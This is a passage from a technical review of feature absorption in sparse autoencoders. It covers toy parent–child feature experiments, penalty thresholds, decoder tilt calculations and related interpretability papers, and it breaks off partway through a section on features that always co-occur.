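A larger experiment had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At k = 11 the autoencoder recovered the features exactly. At k = 5 every latent was a mixture, and at k = 18 some were mixtures while many remained correct. The mixing at k = 5 reduced the reconstruction error. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same cap.

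These results suggest that a sufficient k removes the pressure to mix features that are merely correlated, but they do not show whether the same holds for hierarchical features. In the five-feature experiment, every other feature sometimes occurs without the first, so a latent that always adds the first feature's direction causes errors on those inputs. A child never occurs without its parent, so an absorbing latent causes no such errors, however large k is.

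According to the theorem, two features will start to mix if they sometimes occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. But in the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix at k = 1.8. The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, may explain the difference. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, and for uncorrelated features the other latents carry no further information about it. A parent and child are always positively correlated, so this exception does not apply to them.

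The 50-feature autoencoder learned the correct features when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered the cap k from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11. If absorption behaves in the same way, raising the cap late in training would not undo it.

Their JumpReLU autoencoders, which use a penalty instead of a cap, tended to settle near the true L0 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients. There is less reason to expect this for a strict hierarchy. Going below the true L0 increases reconstruction error when features are only correlated, but the absorbed dictionary goes below it without increasing that error.

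The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so the paper estimates it from the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder vectors, which rises when many latents share components. For BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine begins to climb steeply as L0 falls below about 200, and small classifiers built on a few latents perform best near the same value. Most public autoencoders in the paper's survey have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough because Gemma's curve has a long, nearly flat stretch, and the paper recommends it mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. If the estimate is even approximately right, the cap or penalty in most published autoencoders is tight enough to reward absorption.

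*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a later benchmark, tests autoencoders on hierarchical features at L0 values below and above the true L0. It generates activations from 16,384 known features, 10,880 of which belong to trees where a child can occur only with its parent. The true L0 is 34, the average number of features in an input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder at L0 values from 15 to 45, and none came close to perfect at any setting. The best reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.88 in detecting the true features, while supervised linear classifiers reached 0.97. Higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

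The rise in recall is consistent with reduced absorption, since an absorbed parent latent misses cases but raises no false alarms. However, the benchmark does not measure absorption separately, and its autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, so latents also mix features for lack of space. The figure of 34 is also the wrong comparison for such a narrow dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, an autoencoder with 25 latents for 50 features worked best near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present, rather than 11.

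### HiPACE and the opposite collapse

*HiPACE* (September 2026) gives an exact threshold for "absorption" under an L0 penalty, but for the opposite collapse, in which the child features lose their latents. The formula of Zhang and colleagues is still useful because both effects appear side by side in their setup.

Their generator has a parent direction v and K child-specific directions rᵢ, all orthogonal and of length 1. Child i contributes the vector

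uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where α sets how much the children differ from one another. Each child is present independently with a fixed probability. If k of them are present (k is now a number of children, not a cap), the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their specific directions. The paper compares two ways to represent it.

- **Child coding** uses one latent per child, each writing uᵢ. There is no error, and the cost is λk.
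- **Parent coding** uses a single latent that writes v with activation k. It misses every child-specific part, so the cost is α²k + λ.

Parent coding is at least as cheap when λ(k − 1) ≥ α²k, which gives the threshold

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

For k = 2 the threshold is 2α², and for k = 4 it is about 1.33α². With α = 0.5, these are 0.50 and 0.33. More active children make the collapse easier, because one parent latent then replaces more child latents. With a single active child, the loss is α² + λ for parent coding and λ for child coding, so parent coding never has the lower loss, whatever the sparsity coefficient. If the children are individual words, a token such as "short" has only one active child, because a token is only one word at a time.

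HiPACE treats child coding as the alternative to absorption, but child coding is itself absorption in the sense of the "short" example, because each latent adds v + αrᵢ, the parent's direction together with the child's. The comparison leaves out the intended dictionary, which would have one latent for v and one for each rᵢ. That dictionary is also exact, but it uses k + 1 latents, so its penalty is λ higher than child coding's for every k. With one active child, the penalties are 2λ and λ, as in the two-feature calculation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not predict the gaps Chanin and colleagues described. They attribute those gaps to the dynamics of L1 training, but the L0 calculation shows that an L1 penalty is not necessary for them.

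*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a collapse that is closer to theirs but has a different cause. When an autoencoder has only one latent for a parent and its child, that latent takes on part of the child's direction, and a stronger L1 penalty does not prevent this. With two latents, the same data would produce absorption.

Zhang and colleagues first tested their threshold by simulating 30 combinations of K and α². They computed the loss of both strategies for each sample and recorded the λ at which parent coding had the lower loss on at least half of the samples with two or more active children. All 30 results were within 15% of the prediction. This check compares the same two losses that define the formula, so it confirms the algebra and the use of a typical k for a whole dataset, but not that training finds the strategy with the lower loss. Trained TopK autoencoders, a stronger test, matched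 the predicted transition to within one step of the TopK budget in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, all at K = 16, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside child-specific ones.

The third test used public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and families of nouns from the WordNet dictionary. The preregistered measure was the share of a family's words that had the same strongest latent. The theory predicted that this share would fall as the threshold rose. Passing the test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. The paper attributes the failure largely to family size, since in a small family any one latent is more likely to be the strongest for a large share of the words by chance.

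They then developed a replacement, which measures how much better the decoder vectors match the family's shared direction than they match its individual members. On the families used to develop it, its correlation with the predicted threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They fixed the procedure before testing it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these correlations.

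The replication on new families makes a chance result unlikely, but the result is only loosely connected to the formula. The formula needs k, the number of children active at once, and the analysis substitutes family size. The correlations also hold family size constant, so the predicted threshold varies only with α², the spread of the members around their shared direction. The result shows that decoders favour the shared direction more in tightly clustered families, but does not test how the threshold depends on k.

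## Training the toy model and reading the result

The calculations so far compare dictionaries with hand-picked weights. Training starts from random weights, and gradient descent may not find the dictionary with the lowest loss. Chanin and colleagues therefore generated data from four known features, trained an autoencoder on it, and compared the learned weights with the features.

### The basic experiment

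The toy data have four features, represented by random orthogonal directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. For each training sample, a random draw determines which features are present, and the sample is the sum of their directions.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Feature strength when present | 1.0, without variation |
| Firing rates | 0.25 for feature 0; 0.05 each for features 1, 2 and 3 |
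| Autoencoder | 4 latents, separate encoder and decoder weights |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty with coefficient 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Training samples | 100 million |

Chanin and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoder with SAELens, an open-source library. The autoencoder has as many latents as there are features, so a shortage of latents cannot explain any mistakes. Interference between features cannot explain them either, because the features have orthogonal directions.

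In the control run, all four features occur independently, and the autoencoder recovers them perfectly. Each latent's encoder and decoder vectors both point along a single feature, even though features 0 and 1 occur together by chance on 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25% of inputs.

The only change in the hierarchical run is that feature 1 can now occur only when feature 0 does, which makes feature 0 the parent and feature 1 the child. The child still occurs 5% of the time overall, so it is present in one-fifth of the cases where the parent is. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* lists the trained latents' activations on three sample inputs.

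| Input | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Feature 2's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Feature 2 alone | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second row shows full absorption, with the parent's latent off and the child's latent at almost exactly the predicted activation of √2 ≈ 1.414. In the intended dictionary, both latents would have an activation of 1. The latents for the two independent features are as clean as in the control.

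Slightly incomplete training is a likely cause of the small departures from 1 and √2. The L1 penalty is not the cause, because with this coefficient it shrinks an activation by only λ/2 = 0.000015, and it could not push the child's latent above √2.

The incentive to absorb is tiny in this experiment. Full absorption lowers the expected L1 penalty by 0.029, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per input after multiplying by the coefficient. By comparison, omitting the parent from a single reconstruction adds a squared error of 1. The penalty can still determine the outcome because absorption doesn't increase any other term in the loss.

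### Recognising absorption in the weights

The activations show that the parent's latent has a gap, and the weights show how the autoencoder produces it. Chanin and colleagues plot the cosine between each feature and each latent's encoder and decoder vectors. For the weights in the two-feature calculation, these cosines are:

| | Encoder, parent | Encoder, child | Decoder, parent | Decoder, child |
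|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, parent's latent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Intended, child's latent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed, parent's latent | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbed, child's latent | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The trained autoencoder has the same pattern. The parent's encoder vector has a negative child component, and the child's decoder vector has a positive parent component. The parent's decoder vector and the child's encoder vector look normal, so an inspection limited to those two would miss the absorption.

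The size of the negative component does not measure how much the latent absorbs. Without a bias, any encoder vector f₁ − cf₂ with c of at least 1 gives an activation of 1 on the parent alone and 0 on the joint input. The encoder's cosine with the child can therefore be anywhere from −0.71 to nearly −1 with no change in the latent's behaviour. Training is unlikely to push c far past 1, because a ReLU latent that is already off on joint inputs gets no gradient from them.

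In a language model the true features are unknown, but we can still compare a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. Their cosine is 1 in the intended dictionary, but 0.71 for both the parent and child latents in the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between them might help detect absorption, but warn that it can have other causes.

A commenter on the blog post suggests a related check: comparing the inputs that score highest along a latent's encoder direction with those that score highest along its decoder direction. In the two-feature example, "snake" and "short" both score 1 along the decoder direction of the "starts with S" latent, but along its encoder direction "snake" scores 1 and "short" scores 0. Comparing the lists therefore identifies "short" as the missing token without a labelled list of words that start with S. The commenter expects the decoder list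 to be noisier, because other features that overlap with the decoder direction also affect scores along it.

### The same experiment in superposition

The basic experiment leaves out superposition, so the blog post repeats it with ten features in nine dimensions. The parent is present in 25% of inputs and each of the other nine features in 5%. The child again appears only when the parent does. The L1 coefficient is 3 × 10⁻², a thousand times larger than before. According to the post, a larger coefficient is apparently necessary with more features in superposition.

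Absorption still occurs. The parent's encoder vector has a negative child component, and the child's decoder vector is a mixture of both features. The parent's encoder vector also changes to reduce interference from the eight unrelated features. Interference from overlapping features can therefore cause asymmetry between an encoder vector and its decoder vector even without absorption.

The features' cosines of about ±0.1 are close to the best possible, since ten directions in nine dimensions can all have cosines as small as 1/9 in size, but no smaller. The post describes this as more intense superposition than one would expect in a real language model. That may be true for a typical pair of features, but a real model has many more pairs. If n features share d dimensions, the squared cosines between one feature and all the others add up to at least n/d − 1 on average. This average is about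 0.11 in the toy model and would be at least 9 in a model with ten times as many features as dimensions.

The toy data are also very sparse. The average input contains 0.4 features in the basic experiment and 0.7 in the superposition version. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) studies data with about eight features active at once. Its results differ from those of the toy studies, in which ordinary autoencoders generally learn latents aligned with features under favourable conditions. The paper's possible explanations include the higher density, a plain L1 design that doesn't revive dead latents (latents that never fire), and a strict matching threshold (a cosine of at least 0.95). The superposition experiment therefore shows that absorption persists when features overlap slightly, but not that the pattern would be as clear in a model with many features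 active at once.

### Whether the absorbed dictionary is an optimum

The absorbed dictionary that training found may be the best solution to the training objective, in which case better training would only produce it more reliably. Or it may be a poor solution where gradient descent gets stuck, in which case a better optimiser or a luckier initialisation could avoid it.

In the basic experiment, the inputs include the parent alone, the parent with the child, feature 2 alone and feature 3 alone. These four vectors are linearly independent. If reconstruction is exact and there are no biases, four latents can therefore reconstruct all of them only if the decoder vectors form a basis. Each input then has exactly one possible set of activations, and the activations for a mixture are the sums of the activations for its parts.

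By the triangle inequality, the L1 penalty for each of the four inputs is at least the input's length, which is √2 for the joint input and 1 for the others. Weighting these by how often each part occurs gives a minimum expected penalty of

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.371

The absorbed dictionary reaches this minimum, while the intended dictionary has a penalty of 0.40. No other exact dictionary with four latents reaches it, because doing so requires a decoder vector along each of the four inputs. With a coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁵, allowing some reconstruction error could reduce the total loss only very slightly.

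The same argument applies to the control. When the features are independent, the child sometimes occurs alone, so the four inputs to consider are the four features themselves. Each has length 1, so the minimum is 0.25 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.40. The intended dictionary reaches this minimum, and training found the best available dictionary in both runs.

Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion about absorption with a more general argument. Every optimum must satisfy a condition on pairs of latents, which the absorbed dictionary meets and the intended dictionary does not. Dorrell also analyses very wide dictionaries by rewriting the problem in terms of the similarity between activations for different inputs. With N training inputs and at least N(N+1)/2 latents, the problem becomes convex, so every local minimum is also a global one.

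No real autoencoder is that wide, but the analysis provides a test for narrower ones. If a dictionary is locally optimal and no input has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2, then it is globally optimal, and additional latents could not improve it. (In Dorrell's notation, the limit is λ.)

With only a parent and a child feature, the absorbed dictionary passes because it activates one latent on each nonzero input, and the L1 penalty shrinks that latent's contribution by λ/2. On inputs containing both features, the intended dictionary activates two latents, and the penalty shrinks each contribution by λ/2. Their directions are orthogonal, so the error has length λ/√2, or about 0.71λ, and the dictionary fails.

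The four-latent dictionary from the basic experiment also fails this test, even though it is the best dictionary of that size. When the parent and feature 2 occur together, two latents are active and the error is again 0.71λ. A fifth latent for that combination would lower the loss. The improvements end when every ray of data has its own latent. In the basic experiment, the parent and child have three possible states and features 2 and 3 have two each. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 patterns, or 11 rays without the empty input. Only one of the 11 consists of just the parent and child, and most of the others combine features with no hierarchical relation.

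### Spare latents and combinations without a hierarchy

With spare latents, then, an L1 penalty should produce combination latents even for independent features. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up blog post, describes an experiment with this setup. The data have four independent, orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each present on 20% of inputs with strength 1. The autoencoder has eight latents, twice as many as it needs.

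Ideally, four latents would represent the features and the other four would never fire. In the trained autoencoder, only two latents never fired. Two others were duplicates of each other, and one represented the combination of features 0 and 1. When both features were present, the combination latent fired and the separate latents for features 0 and 1 did not.

*Broken Latents* describes this as very similar to absorption. In both cases, one latent replaces two when both features are present, which leaves gaps in where the separate latents fire. But absorption requires no spare latents, whereas combining two independent features requires a third. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats the two effects as separate problems and calls the combining of independent features "feature composition". Its example is a "red triangle" latent that replaces "red" and "triangle" latents.

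The trained dictionary with eight latents is not an optimum. The expected L1 penalties for exact reconstruction show how much it could still improve.

| Dictionary | Latents used | Expected L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 4 | 0.800 |
| The same, plus a combination latent for one pair | 5 | 0.777 |
| The same, plus combination latents for two separate pairs | 6 | 0.753 |
| One latent per ray | 15 | 0.674 |

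A ReLU encoder can compute all of these. To detect one exact pattern of fixed-strength features, a latent needs a weight of +1 on each feature in the pattern, −1 on every other feature, and a bias of 1 minus the number of features in the pattern. Every mismatch lowers the result by 1, so the latent fires only on that pattern.

Eight latents were therefore enough for a second combination latent, but training left two dead and made another a duplicate. Gradient descent got stuck here with fewer combination latents than would minimise the loss, so better optimisation would have made the mixing worse.

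### Spurious minima as a rival explanation

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) instead links absorption to places where training gets stuck. The theory covers several kinds of sparse dictionary, but it leaves out biases and any sparsity penalty, relying on the activation function to keep the latents sparse.

They first simplify the reconstruction error. If features are rare enough, most nonempty inputs contain only one, and the error is approximately

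M₁‖f₁ − x̂(f₁)‖² + M₂‖f₂ − x̂(f₂)‖² + …

where x̂(f_d) is the reconstruction of feature d on its own. The weight M_d is the probability that feature d occurs alone, multiplied by its average squared strength when present. Once it is fixed which latents fire for which features, this loss is convex in the decoder weights for a given encoder, and in the encoder weights for a given decoder. A partial minimum is a point where changing either set of weights alone does not help, although changing both together still might.

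Tang and colleagues describe a dictionary by listing the features that activate each latent. They call this pattern realizable if some encoder produces it. Their Theorem 3.6 states that if a realizable pattern assigns each feature to exactly one latent, and at least one latent has several features, then some partial minimum has that pattern and positive loss.

Theorem 3.8 applies this framework to hierarchies. In the paper's example, a "dog" latent fires for four breeds: border collie, golden retriever, husky and German shepherd. By the theorem, if this pattern is realizable, so is a pattern in which one breed has its own latent and the "dog" latent fires only for the other three.

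The proof starts with the breed that activates the "dog" latent most weakly. It scales down that latent's encoder vector and adjusts the firing threshold until this breed no longer activates it but all the others still do, then adds a latent that points in the missing breed's direction. This shows that an encoder can produce the gap, but not that the gap lowers the loss or that training would lead to it.

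The split lowers the loss in their framework too. Suppose the four breeds have orthogonal directions and equal weights of 1. A single latent can represent only one direction, so its total squared error over the four breeds is at least 3. Giving one breed its own latent reduces this minimum to 2, all of it from the three breeds that still share a latent. With four latents it reaches 0. The new latent is a step towards one latent per breed, which is ordinary feature splitting.

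Theorem 3.6 also overstates the link to partial minima. Its proof works for the paper's example of two orthogonal features with equal weights, but not in general. Suppose that feature 1 has weight 2, feature 2 has weight 1, and one latent responds equally to both. Its best decoder vector is ⅔f₁ + ⅓f₂. With that decoder, the best activations are 1.2 for feature 1 and 0.6 for feature 2. Each further round of adjusting the decoder and then the encoder doubles the ratio between these activations, so the latent ends up representing feature 1 alone. This example therefore has no partial minimum with the shared pattern, contrary to the theorem.

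Even a corrected theorem would not cover the toy experiment, because the theorem's simplified loss counts only features that occur alone. A child feature always occurs with its parent, so its weight M_d is zero and it disappears from the loss. The approximation therefore discards the inputs where parent and child occur together, which create the incentive to absorb. Tang and colleagues bound the discarded part of the loss by n²C(1 − S)², where n is the number of features, 1 − S is the highest firing rate and C is the largest possible squared error. In the basic experiment this bound is 4² × 0.25² × C = C, which allows the approximation to be off by as much as the largest possible squared error. They acknowledge that they assume extreme sparsity and independent features.

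The dog example also has no separate parent direction for a breed's latent to absorb. "Dog" is present exactly when one of the breeds is, and it is represented only as the group of breeds that activate its latent. In the toy experiment, the parent has its own direction, occurs without the child on 20% of inputs, and contributes to the input alongside the child when both are present.

The two explanations also predict different reconstruction errors. A spurious minimum has a positive error that a better dictionary would remove. The trained toy autoencoder reconstructs its inputs almost perfectly, and the intended dictionary would barely improve reconstruction while increasing the penalty. Another result from Tang and colleagues fits this case better. They show that perfect reconstruction does not identify the true features, because many dictionaries can achieve it. In the toy experiment, the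 L1 penalty selects the absorbed dictionary from these.

Large autoencoders probably do get stuck for other reasons. Tang and colleagues trained one with 131,072 latents on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B and found that reinitialising dead latents after 5,000 of 30,000 steps lowered the final loss. They did not measure absorption in that experiment. Their synthetic benchmark has known features but draws them independently, so it contains no parent and child features on which to test Theorem 3.8.

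## Which co-occurrence patterns trigger absorption

The toy autoencoder recovered independent features and absorbed strictly hierarchical ones, but real concepts co-occur in many other ways. A child may occasionally occur without its parent, and a parent may have several children, which may or may not exclude one another. Whether absorption occurs depends mostly on how often an absorbing latent would add the parent's direction where it does not belong, and how much error that would cause.

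### Tilting one latent

A single calculation covers every pattern that involves two features. As before, f₁ and f₂ are orthogonal and have strength 1 when present, but the child may now occur alone, with probability p₀₁. The parent's latent writes f₁. The child's latent writes a unit vector that is tilted by an angle θ from the child's direction towards the parent's:

d = cosθ·f₂ + sinθ·f₁

At θ = 0 this is the intended dictionary, and at θ = 45° it is full absorption. (The earlier δ equals tanθ.)

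On a joint input, exact reconstruction requires an activation of 1/cosθ from the child's latent and 1 − tanθ from the parent's. The activations add up to

1 + (1 − sinθ)/cosθ

which is about 2 − θ for a small tilt and reaches √2 at 45°. When the child occurs alone, its latent cannot avoid writing some of the parent's direction. The best activation is cosθ, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ, or about θ².

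The saving therefore grows in proportion to θ and the error in proportion to θ². For a small enough angle the saving is larger, so some tilt always lowers the loss if the two features ever occur together and the autoencoder has no decoder bias. For small λ, the best angle is the one at which a further tilt would cost as much as it saves:

p₀₁·sin2θ·(1 + sinθ) = λ·p₁₁

At 45° the left-hand side is about 1.71·p₀₁, so absorption is full once λ reaches about 1.71·p₀₁/p₁₁. Below that value, the angle depends only on the ratio λp₁₁/p₀₁.

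| λp₁₁/p₀₁ | Best tilt θ | Parent's latent on joint inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7° | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 12° | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 23° | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 36° | 0.28 |
| 1.71 or more | 45° | 0 |

In principle the parent's latent could tilt towards the child in the same way. This tilt is usually much smaller, because a general feature often occurs without any particular child, and the tilt would cause an error on each of those inputs.

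### Independent features and the decoder bias

Taken literally, this formula implies that even independent features should mix. If the parent is present on 25% of inputs regardless of the child, p₁₁/p₀₁ is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and the best tilt is about λ/6. The control run cannot test this prediction because its coefficient is 3 × 10⁻⁵, which would make the tilt far too small to see.

A decoder bias removes the effect. Suppose the bias adds a small amount b of the parent's direction to every reconstruction. The parent's latent can then fire b less strongly whenever the parent is present, which lowers the penalty by λb. On inputs without the parent, the bias leaves a squared error of b². The same trade-off between a linear saving and a quadratic cost makes a small positive bias worthwhile. (With exact reconstruction the best bias was zero, and this one also shrinks to zero as λ does.)

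The bias changes the cost of tilting the child's latent. When the child occurs alone, the reconstruction already contains b too much of the parent, and the tilt increases the excess to b + θ. The squared error rises from b² to

(b + θ)² = b² + 2bθ + θ²

The term 2bθ is proportional to θ, like the saving. If the features are independent, the two cancel exactly. Minimising the loss over b and θ together gives, for small λ,

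b = (λ/2)·p₁₀/p₀₀

θ = (λ/2)·(p₁₁/p₀₁ − p₁₀/p₀₀)

The first fraction in the formula for θ is the odds of the parent when the child is present, and the second is its odds when the child is absent. If the features are independent, the odds are equal and the tilt is zero. Positively correlated features tilt towards each other, and negatively correlated ones tilt apart. Dorrell finds the same dependence on covariance in the best decoder for a given set of activations, where the mixing also vanishes as λ approaches zero.

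Chanin and Garriga-Alonso associate correlation with hedging and hierarchy with absorption, and their benchmark generates the two separately. In the tilt formula, correlation and hierarchy differ only in degree. A weak correlation gives a tilt of about λ, which may be negligible, while the first fraction becomes large when one feature nearly implies the other.

Some independent evidence suggests that weak co-occurrence is tolerable. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) tested its own training algorithm on 256 synthetic features in 48 dimensions. The learned weights clearly matched the features only when a measure of co-occurrence stayed below 1/√n, where n is the number of features (here, 1/16). This threshold applies to feature recovery by one algorithm, so it does not show how much co-occurrence triggers absorption.

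All of this assumes one latent per feature. With spare latents, even independent features can produce a combination latent, as in the eight-latent experiment.

### Strict implication and its exceptions

Under strict implication, p₀₁ is zero, so the tilt causes no error and nothing stops it before 45°. The published proof covers this case, where the threshold value of λ for full absorption is zero.

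Rare exceptions raise that value only slightly. If 5% of the child's occurrences lack the parent, p₀₁/p₁₁ is 5/95, and absorption is full from λ ≈ 0.090 upward. With 1% exceptions the threshold is 0.017, and with 0.1% it is 0.0017. Absorption therefore doesn't require a strict hierarchy, but when there are exceptions, a weak enough penalty leaves the features nearly separate.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tested the 5% case at two L1 coefficients, 0.005 and 0.02. Chanin and colleagues report another run with the same co-occurrence pattern in their paper. The parent latent's activation on inputs containing both features gives the angle, and the geometry then predicts both of the child latent's activations.

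| Run | Parent's latent, joint input | Child's latent, joint input | Child's latent, child alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, coefficient 0.005 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Predicted for θ = 21.3° | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Paper | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Predicted for θ = 18.3° | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Blog post, coefficient 0.02 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| Predicted for θ = 45° | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The results agree closely enough to show that the trained autoencoders behave as the calculation describes. At the lower coefficient, the child's latent includes part of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent still fires on joint inputs, but too weakly. At the higher coefficient, the parent's latent does not fire on them. Absorption is then complete, even though 5% of the inputs on which the child's latent fires do not contain the parent. On those inputs, the child's latent outputs half of the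 parent's direction and half of the child's, which leaves a squared error of 0.5.

The formula predicts the angle less accurately from the stated coefficients. With λ = 0.005 and 0.02, it gives activations of 0.95 and 0.83 for the parent's latent, so the trained autoencoders absorbed much more than it predicts. The reason is unclear. Because the formula depends only on λp₁₁/p₀₁, either a stronger effective penalty or rarer exceptions than intended would have the same effect. The results at the two coefficients are at least consistent with each other. The angles at the lower coefficient correspond to a ratio of about 0.8 to 0.9, and the higher coefficient makes the ratio four times larger, well above 1.71, where absorption should be full.

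The geometry also explains an observation that the blog post does not. At the higher coefficient, the encoder vector of the child's latent had a positive component along the parent, which does not happen under strict implication. The latent's activation must be 0.71 on the child alone and 1.41 on the joint input, so the parent has to add 0.71. But the latent must stay off when the parent occurs alone. An encoder with weights of 0.71 on the parent and 1.41 on the child and a bias of −0.71 meets all three requirements. Under strict implication the child never occurs alone, so the latent does not have to distinguish the child alone from the joint input.

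An L0 penalty makes the transition to absorption abrupt, because a slight tilt leaves the parent's latent on and so doesn't reduce the penalty. Full absorption reduces the penalty by λ on each joint input but adds an error of about 0.5 on each child-alone input. It therefore lowers the total loss once λ exceeds about 0.5·p₀₁/p₁₁, where p₀₁ is the probability of a child-alone input and p₁₁ that of a joint input. If the child occurs without the parent 5% of the time, this threshold is 0.026.

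*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports a large experiment that seems to contradict all of this. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs, and the fraction of pairs with a strict parent–child relation ranged from none to all. In 3,500 training runs, no latent met the paper's criterion for merging two features. The lack of merging was unexpected given a proof, cited in the paper, that the absorbed dictionary is the best one for a single nested pair.

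However, the runs without nesting did not recover the features either. In the larger set of 3,300 runs, no setting matched more than 4.6% of the features on average. Absorption is a specific error in a dictionary that otherwise fits the features, and these autoencoders never came close to learning such a dictionary. Nesting also made the child 32 times rarer, down to one input in 1,024, which reduced the possible saving. The experiment shows that the best dictionary can be a poor predictor of what training finds, but it provides little evidence about which co-occurrence patterns cause absorption when training does find most of the features.

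### Range matters more than frequency

A pair of latents satisfies Dorrell's condition at any angle between their decoder vectors if each latent is off at least half the time and still ranges from zero to its maximum on the inputs where the other is off. For pairs that meet these two requirements, there is no need to compute the angle.

For two latents, each input is a point on a plane, with the activation of the parent's latent on the horizontal axis and the activation of the child's latent on the vertical axis.

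| Case | Points that occur | Child's range while parent's latent is off | Parent's range while child's latent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Strict implication, intended dictionary | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | only 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Strict implication, absorbed dictionary | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1.41) | 0 to 1.41 | 0 to 1 |
| Features always together | (0, 0), (1, 1) | only 0 | only 0 |

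When the parent and child features are independent, inputs occur at all four corners of a square, with the parent on the horizontal axis and the child on the vertical. If the child strictly implies the parent, no inputs occur at (0, 1), where the child would appear alone. Inputs at that corner protect the intended dictionary. If the child's latent takes on some of the parent's direction, their reconstruction contains too much of the parent, and the parent's latent cannot subtract the excess because activations are never negative. Without those inputs, nothing penalises the change. Absorption moves the joint inputs from (1, 1) to the vertical axis, so that both latents cover their range again.

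Dorrell trained dictionaries with two latents on three datasets and varied the angle between the features. The features were independent in the first dataset, never off at the same time in the second, and strongly correlated with some exceptions in the third. The latents mixed substantially only where the condition predicted it. In the second dataset, they mixed when the features' directions were closely aligned. In the third, the exceptions kept the solution stable. None of the datasets had strictly hierarchical features, so the evidence for that case comes from the toy experiments described above.

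In principle, a single input with the child alone can make a pair pass, because the condition depends on the largest activation and not on how often it occurs. Absorption can still occur in a pair that passes, as it did with 5% exceptions in the tilt calculation, because the condition is only necessary. It also applies to the decoder vectors that are best for the given activations, which may already be slightly tilted. As λ approaches zero, the tilt vanishes for any fixed rate of exceptions, but under strict implication it stays at 45°. Range therefore determines whether a sufficiently weak penalty is harmless, and frequency determines how weak it has to be.

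The strength of the exceptions matters too. If the child has strength s when it occurs alone and 1 when it occurs with the parent, the error from a tilt is s²·sin²θ. An exception with strength 0.2 therefore adds only 1/25 as much error as one with strength 1.

Dorrell considers such "soft hierarchies" in a different situation, where one of the two concepts has no latent of its own and remains in the reconstruction error. In a strict hierarchy, an optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent has to add some of the labrador direction to the "dog" latent, even if the two directions are orthogonal. This is closer to hedging than to absorption. In the soft example, "yellow" is strong only in daytime scenes and weak otherwise. A "daytime" latent is then unstable only if the yellow and daytime directions point partly away from each other.

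The asymmetry arises because the missing concept's range is cut off only at the high end. When "daytime" is off, "yellow" can still be absent, but it can no longer be strong. Opposed directions require the high end of that range, whereas directions that point partly the same way require only the low end.

### When no feature appears alone

The protective corner has a precedent in older work on matrix factorisation, which also decomposes data into non-negative amounts of learned parts. In 2003, David Donoho and Victoria Stodden studied when such a method finds the correct parts. One of their assumptions was separability, which means that every part appears alone in at least one data point. A hierarchy violates separability by definition because the child feature never appears without its parent, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S".

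Dorrell shows that separable data satisfy the condition on latents if there is also an input with no active features and each feature is small on average compared with its strength when alone. For orthogonal decoder vectors, the requirement for each latent k is

Σ E[zⱼ]/zⱼ(alone) ≤ 1, summed over all other latents j

where E[zⱼ] is the average activation of latent j and zⱼ(alone) is its activation on an input that contains only its feature. With fixed strengths, each term is simply the feature's firing rate. The sum is then the average number of other features present, which must be at most one.

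The independent toy data are easily separable, with 0.40 features per input on average. Data with 5% exceptions are still separable because the child sometimes occurs alone. Under strict implication the child never occurs alone, so the data are not separable. The absorbed dictionary makes them separable again in a different sense, because each of its two latents fires alone on some inputs.

Language model activations are unlikely to meet this requirement, since dozens of features may be active on one token. Some features may still be stable, because separability is sufficient but not necessary. Inputs with several active features can also supply the range that a latent needs. A child feature needs some inputs on which its parent is absent, whatever other features are present.

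### Features that always occur together

Having a heart and having kidneys are a standard philosophical example of two properties with exactly the same instances. If a network represented them as two directions, f₁ and f₂, every input would contain both or neither. With fixed strengths, the only nonzero input would be f₁ + f₂.

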